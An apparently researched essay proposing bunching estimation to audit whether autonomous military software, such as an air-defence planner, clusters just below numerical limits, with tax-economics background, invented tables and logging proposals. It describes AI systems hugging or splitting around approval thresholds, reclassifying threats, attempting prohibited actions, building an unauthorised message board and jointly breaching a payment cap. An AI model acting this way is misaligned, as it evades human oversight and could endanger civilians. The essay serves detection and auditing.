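# Bunching estimation as a test for clustering just below limits on autonomous military action

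## What bunching estimation is and why it might be applied to military logs

Bunching estimation is a statistical method from public economics, the study of taxes and public spending. When a rule changes at some number, cases often cluster just on the side that people prefer. For example, firms report earnings a little under the level at which a higher tax or a costly regulation begins, and some employees work slightly fewer hours than would make them full-time. The method compares the number of cases next to the threshold with the number that would be there if the threshold did not exist, and uses the difference to measure how strongly people respond to the rule.

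Autonomous military systems can operate under numerical rules too. Software that directs air defences might be allowed to fire a certain number of times before a human has to approve more. If the software, or the people who configure it, regularly keep its activity just below that limit, human approval is seldom required, even though each record looks lawful on its own. Bunching estimation might detect this pattern because it analyses many records together and needs no access to the software itself. Searches of the literature found no published audit of this kind for the logs of any autonomous military system. The application is therefore a proposal, and the evidence for and against it has to come from other records.

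### From nuisance to measurement

Before economists found a use for the clustering of earnings at tax thresholds, they treated it as an obstacle, according to the World Bank's *Ready, Set, Bunch!*, an introduction for economists new to the method. Researchers wanted to know how much people change their earnings when a tax changes. Where the tax changed only above a threshold, clustering at the threshold made simple estimates hard to interpret, so researchers had to model both the tax schedule and people's reactions to it in detail.

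In 2010 the economist Emmanuel Saez published a model that converts the amount of bunching at a tax threshold into an estimate of how responsive earnings are to tax. He also found that self-employed people bunched at one such threshold while wage earners did not, probably because self-employed people have more say over the income they declare. Bunching requires a person or piece of software with enough control over the recorded number to place it near the threshold.

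Crowding also undermines a related method, regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above a threshold with cases just below it, for example pupils who barely passed an exam with pupils who barely failed. That method assumes that nobody has manipulated who falls on which side. Bunching estimation does not make this assumption and instead estimates the share of manipulators.

The approach spread quickly. In *Bunching*, a review of the field, Kleven (2016) linked this growth to the increasing supply of administrative data and found applications well beyond tax, including welfare programmes, education, regulation and private-sector prices. In one of the education studies, which the World Bank post cites, Diamond and Persson examined teachers who moved pupils' test scores up over the pass mark. This case matters for any audit because the people who kept the record, rather than the pupils,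 created the bunching.

### The basic terms in one tax example

Imagine a country with a flat income tax of 20 per cent and a tax credit of 2,000 for everyone who declares no more than 50,000 a year. A person who declares exactly 50,000 pays 8,000 and keeps 42,000. A person who declares 51,000 gets no credit, pays 10,200 and keeps 40,800. The extra 1,000 of income leaves that person 1,200 worse off, and they would have to declare more than 52,500 to keep more than 42,000.

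Declared income is the *running variable*, the recorded quantity to which the threshold applies. The threshold is a *notch* because crossing it brings a one-off cost. If the government had instead raised the tax rate to 40 per cent on every unit above 50,000, the threshold would be a *kink*, because each further unit would be taxed more but the tax on the first 50,000 would not change. Kleven defines kinks more generally as breaks in the slope of the choices open to a person, and notches as breaks in their level. A *hard cap* is stricter than either because the system itself blocks anything beyond the limit, as if the tax form could not accept a figure over 50,000.

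Now suppose the tax office sorts declarations into bands of 1,000 and gets these invented counts:

| Declared income | Expected without the threshold | Recorded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49,001–50,000 | 400 | 640 | +240 |
| 50,001–51,000 | 390 | 290 | −100 |
| 51,001–52,000 | 380 | 300 | −80 |
| 52,001–53,000 | 370 | 310 | −60 |

The "expected" column is part of the *counterfactual distribution*, the distribution of declared income that the office would have recorded without the threshold. This distribution can't be observed, so analysts usually infer it by fitting a smooth curve to the bands too far from the threshold to be affected by the rule, then extending it across the bands near the threshold. The 240 extra declarations just below 50,000 are the *excess mass*, and the shortfall of 240 above it is the *missing mass*. Some people remain in the costly bands, perhaps because they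 cannot adjust their income or have not noticed the rule.

Excess and missing mass match here because everyone who moved came from just above the threshold and nobody left the tax register. The World Bank post sets out two assumptions behind such a calculation. Movement must go in one direction and stay within a limited range, and the counterfactual distribution must be well-behaved, which in practice usually means smooth across the threshold. The post describes the first assumption as often weaker than it sounds but warns that the second may be fairly strong. That warning matters because every number in the last column depends on a column of estimates.

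A *density test* checks only whether the frequency of cases changes sharply at the threshold, as it does here, falling from 640 to 290. A *placebo limit* is a value where no rule applies, such as 40,000 in this country. If the method also finds clustering there, people may simply like round numbers, and the clustering at 50,000 is much weaker evidence that they are responding to the limit.

### Limits an autonomous system can have

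For a military system, a *limit* is a number that a rule forbids the system to exceed, or lets it exceed only with approval or a penalty. The simplest limit caps the number of actions per period. Others restrict how long a system may operate before a human renews its permission, or how large an area it may cover. A limit can also apply to expected harm, so that a senior human must approve any strike whose estimated civilian casualties exceed a set number.

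The method suits some of these limits better than others. A count is easy to record but comes only in whole numbers, so there are few values near the limit to compare. Limits in minutes or metres allow a finer comparison. Expected harm is an estimate, so whoever produces it can bring a strike under the limit by changing the estimate without changing the strike, much as the teachers altered scores without changing what the pupils knew. Restrictions on the type of target may matter more than any of the others for protecting civilians, but the method cannot test them because they involve no number.

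### What the international drafts contain

Diplomats have discussed similar restrictions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty with 128 parties. The treaty's Group of Governmental Experts has worked for years on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). In 2023 the group concluded that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*.

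The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a later working draft, is more detailed. Under its provisional wording of 18 December 2025, states should restrict the scale of an operation, including target types, duration, geographical scope and "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously". A separate item would confine the systems to a defined perimeter. The draft contains no figures for these limits.

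The draft still contained similar language in the final week of talks. Human Rights Watch's statement of 1 September 2026, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), urged states to keep paragraph 36, with its restrictions on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements. The expert group adopted its report by consensus three days later, but the text changed in between. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, shows the chair deleting one paragraph, rewording others and sending the four on human control to an informal evening session. The following week, Austria's delegate complained of deleted paragraphs and last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, in remarks recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting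 Parties to the Convention*. The 1 September list is therefore good evidence of the dimensions states had in mind, but weaker evidence of the wording they adopted.

Two paragraphs of the report are relevant to numerical limits. Paragraph 25, which EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) analyses, characterises these weapons by their ability to identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. On the day of adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, Turkey told the meeting that it understood paragraph 36D to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. A limit on interceptions or flying time is such a parameter. Turkey added that the report created no new legal obligations.

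Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nonetheless called the report a sufficient foundation for treaty negotiations. The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" rather than to negotiate one. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that at two in the morning on the last night, a draft still had states "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three both were gone, reportedly after Russian objections. The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed the result as a mandate to begin drafting, in a release that Ziegler (2026) reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) stressed that the agreement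 leaves open whether any future measures will bind states. This process has therefore not yet produced a binding figure for an auditor to test against, and the numbers would have to come from national rules or from the orders for a particular mission.

### Twenty interceptions in six hours

Suppose an audit covers a defensive planner, which is software that matches incoming missiles and drones to interceptors and gives the order to fire. The planner may make up to 20 interceptions in a six-hour window and needs human approval for more. The windows begin at midnight, 06:00, noon and 18:00, so a year contains 1,460 of them. The running variable is the number of interceptions in a window. The limit is a notch because the 21st interception has to wait for an officer's decision. It would be a hard cap if nobody could approve a 21st and the launcher were blocked from firing.

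Suppose 23 incoming objects in one window meet the planner's usual criteria for interception. A planner that *complies* with the limit fires at 20, sends the officer a request for the other three and acts on the answer. *Threshold-hugging* means choosing actions so that the recorded quantity stays just under a limit because the limit is there. A window that ends on exactly 20 counts as "just under", because the planner needs to send a request only from the 21st interception. Here the planner might reclassify three of the 23 objects as harmless, so that it makes 20 interceptions and sends no request. *Splitting* means dividing one larger action into several recorded actions, each under the limit. If a raid of 30 objects arrives shortly before 06:00, the planner could delay some of its shots so that 18 fall in the first window and 12 in the next.

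The hugged window produces the same log entry as a quieter one in which only 20 objects arrived and the planner intercepted them all. Both entries show 20 interceptions, no request for approval and no forbidden act. The windows differ in how many interceptions the planner would have made without the limit, 23 in the first and 20 in the second, and no log can record what would have happened under a different rule. A log that also listed the objects the planner tracked and left alone would give some evidence of it.

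With a year of windows, an analyst can estimate how many more end at the limit than expected. Suppose the counts further from the limit suggest that 12 of the 1,460 windows should end on exactly 20 interceptions, but the log has 31. The excess mass is 19 windows. The analyst cannot tell which of the 31 windows are the excess, and cannot yet attribute the excess to hugging, because a run of refused requests would also leave windows at exactly 20.

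Hugging can happen without anyone intending it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, points out that machine-learning systems can exploit opportunities their designers did not foresee. If developers trained the planner with a penalty for delay, and approval takes time, it could stay at 20 because doing so scored well in training. A commander who found the approval procedure tiresome could produce the same counts by adjusting the planner's criteria. Bunching estimation needs records to form a distribution, but Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that when drones fly behind enemy lines under electronic jamming, nobody can verify afterwards what they saw or targeted.

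Splitting creates a different problem. The raid of 30 objects is logged as 18 and 12, so a count of windows at exactly the limit of 20 would miss it. The times of the individual shots might reveal it by showing a lull just before 06:00 and a burst just after.

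## Why different kinds of limit leave different patterns

The number of cases that pile up at a limit and the shape of the distribution just above it both depend on the consequences of crossing it. Economists have derived the patterns for kinks and notches from models of taxpayers and compared them with millions of tax returns. Most taxpayers respond much less than the models predict, for reasons that may not apply to software.

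### A kink leaves a spike

In Saez's model, people weigh the money they keep against the effort of earning it. Each further unit of income takes more effort than the last, so everyone reaches a point where earning more is no longer worth it. People keep a share s₀ of each unit they earn up to a threshold k, and a smaller share s₁ of each unit above it. A person with earning capacity A who kept the same share s of every unit would choose an income of A × sᵉ. The exponent e is the *elasticity*, roughly the percentage by which income rises when the share kept rises by 1 per cent.

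People who would earn less than k while keeping s₀ don't change their earnings, since the higher tax starts above their income. People with a very high earning capacity would earn more than k even while keeping only s₁, so they stay above the threshold but earn less than they would without the higher tax. Between these groups are people who would earn more than k at the old rate but not at the new one. They earn exactly k and form the spike.

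Huang (2026), in *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs*, sets the model out in logarithms, in which equal distances stand for equal percentage differences. The size of the kink is d = log(s₀/s₁). Someone who keeps s₁ of each unit instead of s₀ chooses an income that is lower by d × e in logs. Everyone whose unconstrained income lies above the threshold by no more than d × e therefore moves down to it. The spike contains the part of the counterfactual distribution inside that interval, and if the density is roughly flat there:

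share of cases at the threshold ≈ density × d × elasticity

With an elasticity of 0.6 and d = 0.15 (a tax rate that rises from 20 to about 31 per cent at the threshold), the interval is 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09 wide in logs. If the threshold is 50,000, everyone who would have declared between 50,000 and about 54,700 declares 50,000. If the density is 0.4, each step of 0.01 in logs, or about 1 per cent of income, holds 0.4 per cent of all cases. The spike is then 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.036, or 3.6 per cent of cases.

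No gap appears above the spike. People who would have declared a little more than 54,700 also keep less of each extra unit, so they now declare a little more than 50,000 and fill the space left by those who moved to the spike.

Researchers usually run this calculation in reverse, estimating the elasticity from the size of the spike. Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2022), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, show that kinks cannot identify the elasticity without assumptions about the density inside the interval.

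### Danish wage earners and the cost of adjusting

In the model, everyone can move to the threshold without difficulty. In *Adjustment Costs, Firm Responses, and Micro vs. Macro Labor Supply Elasticities*, Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2011) used Danish tax records from 1994 to 2001, with 17.9 million yearly observations of wage earners, to examine what happens when moving is difficult. The share that people kept of each further krone fell by about 30 per cent at the threshold for the top tax, a large kink, and by about 10 per cent at the threshold for the middle tax, a small one.

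There was a clear spike at the top threshold, where the excess equalled 81 per cent of the number of people the researchers would have expected in a band of 1,000 kroner. At the middle threshold the excess was only 6 per cent. A smaller kink should produce a smaller spike, but with the same elasticity as at the top threshold, the excess would have been 16 per cent. Among people who were near the top threshold in one year and near the middle one two years later, the excess was 54 per cent at the top threshold and 6 per cent at the middle one, so the difference was not because richer people respond more to tax.

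Chetty and colleagues explain the difference by the cost of changing jobs. In their model, employers offer jobs with fixed hours, and a worker who wants different hours must bear a cost to search for another job. Workers search only if the gain exceeds that cost, so one large kink moves more of them than two small kinks that add up to the same tax change. Even the large kink gave people little reason to search, because with an elasticity of 0.5, a worker who ignored it would lose only about 2 per cent of consumption. Self-employed people, who don't have to find an employer with the right hours, bunched sharply at both large and small kinks.

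Employers and unions responded too. About 60 per cent of wage earners had few or no deductions, so they reached the top tax at the same wage, and jobs paying about that wage were unusually common. Workers with large deductions also bunched at that wage, although their own tax rate did not change there. A spike can therefore include cases to which the limit did not apply.

### A notch leaves a spike and a gap

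In the earlier tax example, people who declare slightly more than 50,000 work more but keep less than at the threshold, and they don't keep as much again until they declare 52,500. Nobody who can choose freely should therefore declare between 50,000 and 52,500, regardless of how much they mind working. Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, call such a region strictly dominated. Its width here is the lost tax credit divided by the share kept of each unit, 2,000 / 0.8 = 2,500.

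Some people who would have declared more than 52,500 also move down, because the little extra money they would keep is not worth the effort. How far above 52,500 this extends depends on the elasticity. The last person to move is indifferent between stopping at the threshold and earning the best available income above it. If the elasticity were zero, everyone in the dominated region would still move, whereas a kink would produce no spike.

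Some real taxpayers do declare incomes in the dominated region. Kleven and Waseem use them to measure *frictions*, meaning whatever stops people from responding, such as inattention or an inability to adjust. In the earlier table of invented counts, the bands from 50,001 to 52,000 lie wholly inside the dominated region. The tax office expected 770 declarations there but recorded 590, so about 77 per cent of people stayed where the model predicts nobody would be. If the 240 who moved are the other 23 per cent, about 240 / 0.23, or somewhat over 1,000, would have moved without frictions.

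This correction assumes that obstacles keep the same share of people in place throughout the range from which people would otherwise move. But people farther above the threshold gain less from moving, so smaller obstacles are enough to keep them in place. The corrected figure is therefore probably too low.

### Frictions in Pakistani tax returns

Pakistan's income tax suited this method because each bracket applied a single rate to a person's whole income. At 500,000 rupees, one more rupee of income added 12,500 rupees to a self-employed person's tax bill and 5,000 to a wage earner's. Kleven and Waseem analysed all of the about 4 million returns that individuals filed for the tax years 2006 to 2009.

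The full study, which Waseem reprinted in *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, found excess mass below every notch it examined and missing mass above. Its closest analysis was of self-employed people who did not report round thousands, at the notches from 300,000 to 600,000 rupees. Their excess was 1.7 to 5.5 times the number expected in a 500-rupee band. Among wage earners, the excess was only 0.3 to 0.8 times the expected number.

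In the dominated regions, about 90 per cent of wage earners and 50 to 80 per cent of the self-employed had not responded at all, so without frictions the spikes would have been about ten times as large for wage earners and two to five times as large for the self-employed. Even so, the elasticities were small, mostly between 0.05 and 0.15 for the self-employed on the cautious estimate and about 0.05 or lower for wage earners. A notch can produce a big spike even when people have only a weak tendency to respond, because crossing it is so expensive.

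Inattention or confusion explains part of the friction. Between 15 and 30 per cent of people in the dominated regions had worked out a tax bill that did not match their declared income, compared with 5 to 10 per cent of those just below a notch. Almost everyone in a dominated region had left it after three years.

A kink gives no comparable measure of frictions. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem 2012), an earlier version of the study, points out that a kink can produce the same spike when people are very responsive but face large frictions as when they are barely responsive and face none. At a notch, the number of people left in the gap distinguishes these cases. The paper also describes a 2008 reform that in effect replaced the wage earners' notches with kinks. The spikes and gaps at the old notches disappeared, and any bunching at the new kinks was too small to be statistically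 significant. An audit is therefore more likely to detect avoidance of a notch than avoidance of a modest kink.

### The limit of 20 interceptions as a notch, a kink and a hard cap

The same reasoning gives predictions for the planner that may make up to 20 interceptions in six hours without approval. Suppose m incoming objects meet its usual criteria for interception in one window. In this example, with invented numbers, stopping at 20 causes a loss of (m − 20)²/2. Each additional object left alone adds more to the loss because the planner skips the least dangerous ones first. If the planner requests approval, the officer agrees and it makes all m interceptions, but the delay causes a loss of 8.

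Stopping at 20 interceptions carries a penalty of 0.5 when a window needs 21, 2 when it needs 22 and 4.5 when it needs 23, all less than the penalty of 8 for requesting approval. The two penalties are equal at 24, and above that the penalty for approval is smaller. If the planner requests approval in a tie, windows that need 21 to 23 interceptions end at 20, while those that need 24 or more go ahead in full.

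Replacing the approval procedure with a penalty of 3 for each interception above 20 turns the notch into a kink. Leaving a third object alone adds 2.5 to the cost, less than the penalty, but leaving a fourth adds 3.5. The planner therefore leaves three objects alone in every window that needs 23 or more interceptions. The table applies these rules to the busiest windows of an invented year. The counts at 20 match the earlier example, in which an analyst expected 12 windows and found 31.

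| Interceptions recorded | No limit | Notch: approval costs 8 | Kink: penalty of 3 each | Hard cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 20 | 12 | 31 | 31 | 41 |
| 21 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 22 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 23 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 24 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 25 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 26 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 27 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The notch and the kink produce the same spike, so an analyst has to look above 20 to tell them apart. The notch leaves a gap from 21 to 23, after which the counts return to normal. The kink leaves no gap, because the penalty moves every busier window down by three. A planner that always requested approval and always got it would produce the "no limit" column.

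The hard cap produces the largest spike, with no cases above it. In the tax model, it corresponds to a kink where people keep nothing they earn above the threshold. Every case that would have exceeded the cap, by however much, therefore moves down to it. This spike is not evidence of avoidance, because the system would have blocked the 21st interception regardless of the planner's incentives.

The planner's gap is also weaker evidence than the taxpayers' gap. A person who declares 51,000 works more and gets less money than at 50,000, so something must be preventing them from moving. A planner that makes a 21st interception causes a delay but also stops one more incoming object. If the penalty for each missed object were 10, the planner would always request approval and there would be no gap. Windows with 21 to 23 interceptions could therefore mean that the planner was unable to stop at 20,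 or that the extra interceptions were worth the delay. Kleven and Waseem's measure of frictions does not carry over unless the auditor knows the planner's penalties for delay and missed objects.

### How far a planner resembles a taxpayer

The tax models assume that people's preferences are stable. A planner running one version of its software probably meets this assumption better than people do, because it weighs its options the same way in every window. In Huang's model, everyone has the same elasticity and differs only in earning capacity, much as windows differ in the number of incoming objects. But a software update can change how the planner weighs its options overnight, and a commander can change the settings between missions. A log that covers several versions mixes several distributions, and an analyst who separates them has fewer windows in each.

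Taxpayers also have to know where the thresholds are, and many in Pakistan apparently did not. People paid the higher self-employed rates if at least half their income came from self-employment, so those at exactly 50 per cent paid the higher rates, unlike those exactly at the other notches. Some people nevertheless reported exactly 50 per cent. Waseem suggests that they may have misunderstood the rule or just reported two equal amounts. Any limit in whole numbers also needs a rule for whether the limit itself is allowed. A planner with a limit of 20 in its settings has both the exact figure and the rule for whether 20 is allowed.

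A planner that learned its behaviour in training may have no such setting. If it trained in a simulator with a limit of 15, it might keep stopping at 15 when deployed under a limit of 20, and a bunching test at 20 would miss the pattern.

The calculation above also assumes that the planner has the value of m from the start, but in practice objects may arrive one at a time over six hours. If the planner let the 21st, 22nd and 23rd pass and then requested approval for the 24th, it could not go back for the earlier ones and would record 21 interceptions, which falls within the predicted gap. A clean gap is therefore likely only if objects arrive together or the planner can forecast arrivals well.

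Free adjustment is the assumption that fails most clearly for people. Gelber, Jones and Sacks estimated that Americans faced a fixed cost of around $280 to adjust their earnings when the rules for reducing their Social Security benefits changed. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, which models people who get only occasional chances to adjust, reports that South African small businesses with paid tax practitioners bunched more sharply than others. Wage earners may have to find a new job to change their earnings, but software can compare its options before every shot, so it could respond to a limit that most wage earners would ignore. It may still be unable to stop at exactly 20. If it engages drones in groups, for example, it might have to stop at 18 or 19, which would spread the spike over several values.

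Finally, the basic models treat each period separately. Marx (2024), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, shows how this can mislead even at a notch. A worker who turns down a raise to stay under an income limit starts the next year on a lower income, so bunching in one year can change incomes far from the limit in the next. Interception counts in successive windows can be linked too. A planner that delays shots until after 06:00 adds to the next window's count, and one that stops early has more interceptors left for the morning. Windows with counts far from the limit, which an analyst would use to estimate the counterfactual distribution, might then already reflect the limit's effects.

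## What the logs would have to record

The simplest bunching estimate needs only one number per window, the count of interceptions. An auditor who wants to know why so many windows end at 20 also needs a record of what the planner tried to do, what stopped it and which rule applied at the time.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) proposes a record that could serve as a model. It has one row for each attempt by an AI agent, which is software that carries out tasks in many steps, and is meant to help estimate how often agents go beyond what their operators approved. A planner that stays just below a limit never crosses it, but an audit would need much of the same information. The table shows an invented log entry for a 21st interception that an officer approved.

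| Field | Example entry | Nearest field in Bouke's record |
|---|---|---|
| Action and unit of count | One object engaged with two interceptors | Type of event; attempt number in a stated unit |
| Time and window | 03:41, window from 00:00 to 06:00 | None |
| Limit in force | 20 objects per window | Number of attempts allowed |
| Planner had the limit | Yes | Whether the agent knows the number |
| Proposed or blocked | Proposed at 03:40, not blocked | Whether a forbidden attempt took effect |
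| Approval | Requested 03:40, granted 03:41 | Whether the agent tried to stop or escalate, and whether that worked |
| Situation | 23 objects tracked | Whether the agent could finish the task within its permissions |
| Software | Version 4.2, settings file 17 | Model and test conditions |
| Purpose | Raid 112 | Group of runs with a shared task |

Bouke has demonstrated the record on only one public benchmark. None of the 102 published safety evaluations Bouke examined released everything the record requires, although their designers usually control the test environment and can log every step far more easily than an army can in combat.

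### What counts as one action

An "interception" could mean one interceptor launched, one object fired at, or one burst against a group. Suppose the rule limits the number of objects, the log records launches, and the planner fires two interceptors at each object. If the planner stops at 20 objects, the log will show 40 launches. An analyst who looks for clustering at 20 launches is then examining windows with only ten objects, where the limit has no effect.

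A loosely defined unit also lets the planner get around the limit. If a burst against five drones counts as one interception, the planner can shoot down far more than 20 drones without approval by waiting until they fly close together.

Bouke found 17 different units in the 102 evaluations, ranging from a single tool use to a minute of running time. A second reader examined 30 of the evaluations and agreed with the first reading on the unit only half the time. Bouke therefore asks evaluators to fix the unit in advance and apply it the same way in all conditions. A military log would need the same rule, because changing the unit halfway through the year would shift the whole distribution.

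### The window and the limit in force

The planner's windows start at fixed times, so the planner can make 20 interceptions just before 06:00 and 20 more just after without asking anyone. A rolling limit prevents this by counting all interceptions in the previous six hours. To check a rolling limit, the analyst needs the exact time of every interception, since totals for fixed windows don't show how close together the interceptions were.

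Counting interceptions over the wrong kind of window can hide clustering just below the limit. Suppose the limit is rolling, and the planner makes 20 interceptions between 03:00 and 09:00, 13 of them before 06:00, then makes no more until noon. Fixed windows with a boundary at 06:00 would give counts of 13 and 7, neither of them close to the limit.

The drawback of rolling windows is that they overlap. If a new six-hour window starts every minute, a year contains more than half a million of them, but one busy night affects hundreds. An analyst who treated the windows as independent would think the estimate far more precise than it is.

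Each log entry would have to record the limit in force, because the limit may change. Suppose a commander lowers it from 20 interceptions per window to 15 for three months. If the planner tends to stop right at the limit, more windows will end at 15 during those months. An analyst who tests only at 20 would treat these windows as part of the normal pattern, which could distort the expected count at 20. If every entry includes the limit, the analyst can measure each window's distance from its own limit, so that 15 under a limit of 15 and 20 under a limit of 20 both count as zero. Approvals can change the limit too. If an officer allows three more interceptions after the planner reaches 20, the planner may then have an incentive to stop at 23, unless the officer lifted the limit for the rest of the window.

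The log should also show whether the planner had the limit in its settings or instructions. If the planner didn't have the limit and windows still cluster at 20, the auditor should look first at the operators, any automatic block and the limits used in training. Ninety of the 102 evaluations do not report whether the agent had information about its attempt limit. Bouke warns that agents with this information may behave differently as their attempts run out, so a result measured under one attempt limit may not hold under another. For the same reason, an audit of a planner with a limit of 20 would be weak evidence about the same planner with a limit of 40.

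### Blocked attempts and lost requests

Under a hard cap, a planner that tries to make a 21st interception and one that stops voluntarily both end the window at 20. Bouke separates such cases with a simple product:

chance of crossing a boundary = chance of trying × chance that the attempt succeeds

A log of completed actions records only the rate of attempts multiplied by the rate at which they succeed. In one study that Bouke cites, an AI model attempted prohibited actions in 82 per cent of runs and carried them out in 41 per cent. In another, a model attempted them in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3. A log of completed actions would make the second model look much more restrained, at 12 per cent against 41, even though it attempted prohibited actions more often. Only 23 of the 102 evaluations distinguish blocked attempts from successful ones, and 12 of those do so only partly.

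A blocked 21st shot, or a request for approval that an officer refused, is evidence against the planner hugging the limit. Suppose the log shows such a refusal in 14 of the 31 windows that ended at 20 shots in the earlier example. The planner complied with the rule in those windows. The other 17 are only 5 more than the 12 expected, so refusals would explain most of the excess.

Requests can also fail before anyone sees them. Bouke describes a case in which an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort a task, but a misconfiguration stopped the command from working. The model tried seven more times. A log of outcomes alone would show an agent that carried on. Similarly, if jamming cut the planner's link to the officer, a log kept at the officer's end would show no request, and a window in which the planner followed the rule would look like hugging the limit. The log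 therefore has to record when the planner sends a request, whether it arrives and what the officer answers.

### What the planner faced

The number of incoming objects is the best available evidence of how many interceptions were needed in a window. That count should come from radar tracks saved before the planner sorts them, because the planner's own list of threats would leave out any objects it had reclassified as harmless.

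In Bouke's record, evaluators use a written rule to fill in a similar field for whether the agent could have completed its task within its permissions. People who judge this afterwards often disagree. Bouke also examined 22 reports of incidents involving AI agents, and nine did not settle the question. A second reader assessed the same reports and agreed with the first reading in only 55 per cent of cases.

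In one of the incidents, OpenAI's agents built an unauthorised message board during a test. From OpenAI's figures, Bouke calculates that tasks no model had solved were about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as solved tasks. A planner's behaviour at its limit could likewise depend on whether 20 interceptions are enough to deal with a raid. A year with many raids of 21 to 23 objects would then produce more windows at 20 than a quiet year, even if nobody had changed the planner.

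Every entry also needs the software version and its settings, so that analysts can study each version separately and re-run the planner on the same inputs with a different limit.

### Small payments under a shared cap

The last field in the table links actions that serve one purpose. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Microsoft and two universities, shows what an auditor can miss without that field.

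In one simulation, a customer asks five of a company's AI service agents for compensation over 12 days, without volunteering what the others have already paid. Each agent can pay up to $20 on its own authority, but only once, and needs a finance agent's approval for more. A company rule caps the total for one customer at $40 per calendar quarter, but five payments of $20 would come to $100.

No software enforced the $40 cap. The cap and a clause against splitting payments were in a handbook that the agents had to search for. Checking the customer's payment history took six simulated minutes, when the target for a whole case was six to ten. Paying compensation also raised the customer satisfaction score, which was the main performance target for two of the five agents.

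The researchers ran the simulation six times with each of ten AI models. In 47 of the 60 runs, two or more agents together broke the $40 cap although no single payment exceeded $20. The number of such runs ranged from two to six per model.

In one run the first three agents paid $15, $20 and $5, which used up the cap exactly. The billing agent then looked up the total and paid another $10. The service recovery agent saw that the total was now $50 and added $15, bringing it to $65.

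A threshold test on single entries would find nothing forbidden, because none of these five payments exceeds the $20 limit. Even if many payments in such a log clustered at $20, this would suggest only that agents were avoiding the finance agent, and it could not show that the totals had passed $40. Adding up the payments per customer and quarter shows the breach without estimating a counterfactual distribution. A bunching test on the totals would become useful if the agents kept stopping just short of the shared cap.

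Totals can also help to detect splitting. Suppose a planner needs approval for any strike that uses more than 10 munitions, and its log contains many strikes with 8 to 10 munitions but hardly any with 11 to 15. The analyst could add up the munitions used against each target within six hours. If the totals show no gap between 11 and 15, the planner may have divided larger strikes into smaller ones. If the gap remains, the planner probably used fewer munitions per target.

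A total above the limit does not prove splitting, however. The service agents were answering five separate requests from a customer whom the researchers had instructed to hide earlier payouts, not dividing one large payment between them. An attacker who sends drones in small waves could likewise cause small, lawful actions that add up to a large one.

Each service agent's record would contain at most one permitted payment. If several planners share a limit, the auditor needs all of their logs.

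The logs would have to record which actions belong together, and the planner is a poor source for this because it can assign the two halves of a strike to different purposes. A mechanical rule such as "same target within six hours" is harder to evade, although it will sometimes group unrelated decisions. The auditor should choose the rule before seeing the results, because trying several and keeping the one that produces a cluster would make false alarms likely.

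The log must also record when the controls changed. Ma and colleagues had other AI agents redesign the workflow, and no total exceeded the $40 cap in 20 new runs with one model. If a new control blocks any payment that would break the cap, totals may cluster at $40 because of the block rather than the agents' choices.

### What US rules require

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit, and it requires the department's testing office to set standards for collecting data once a system is in service. Weapons must also complete engagements within the time, area and other constraints that commanders intend, and must stop or ask an operator if they cannot. But the directive doesn't list the fields a log must contain, so a log of completed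 interceptions might satisfy its wording even if it omitted blocked attempts and the limit in force.

The defensive planner could also avoid one of the directive's stricter checks. Before most new autonomous weapons enter service, senior officials must verify that somebody is monitoring for changes in the weapons' surroundings, data and use. The directive exempts operator-supervised systems that defend a staffed base against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and drones from this check, but the general requirement for auditable data still applies to them.

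It is less clear whether the directive covers planning software. It defines an autonomous weapon by its ability to select and engage targets, a definition that could include a planner. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that people still read the definition as referring to drones and munitions, and that the department should extend it to the software that directs them. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days, so the 2023 wording may no longer apply.

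Proposals in Congress are more specific about records. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June, would require records of "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" in enough detail for reviewers to check compliance after an engagement. That requirement would probably cover an officer's answers to requests, and perhaps the planner's reasons for leaving an object alone. The clause does not mention blocked actions, software versions or links between actions.

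Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a Senate committee has included a similar requirement in its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House version was less specific, and Liang was unsure whether the Senate text would pass.

Such a repository could not replace a full log. A window that ends lawfully at 20 is not an incident, so it might never enter the repository. The analyst also needs all the uneventful windows with 5 or 12 interceptions to estimate how many should end at 20. Bouke found a related gap in the incident reports, which describe the attempt that succeeded but not how many attempts came before it or how many the system blocked.

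### Altered and classified logs

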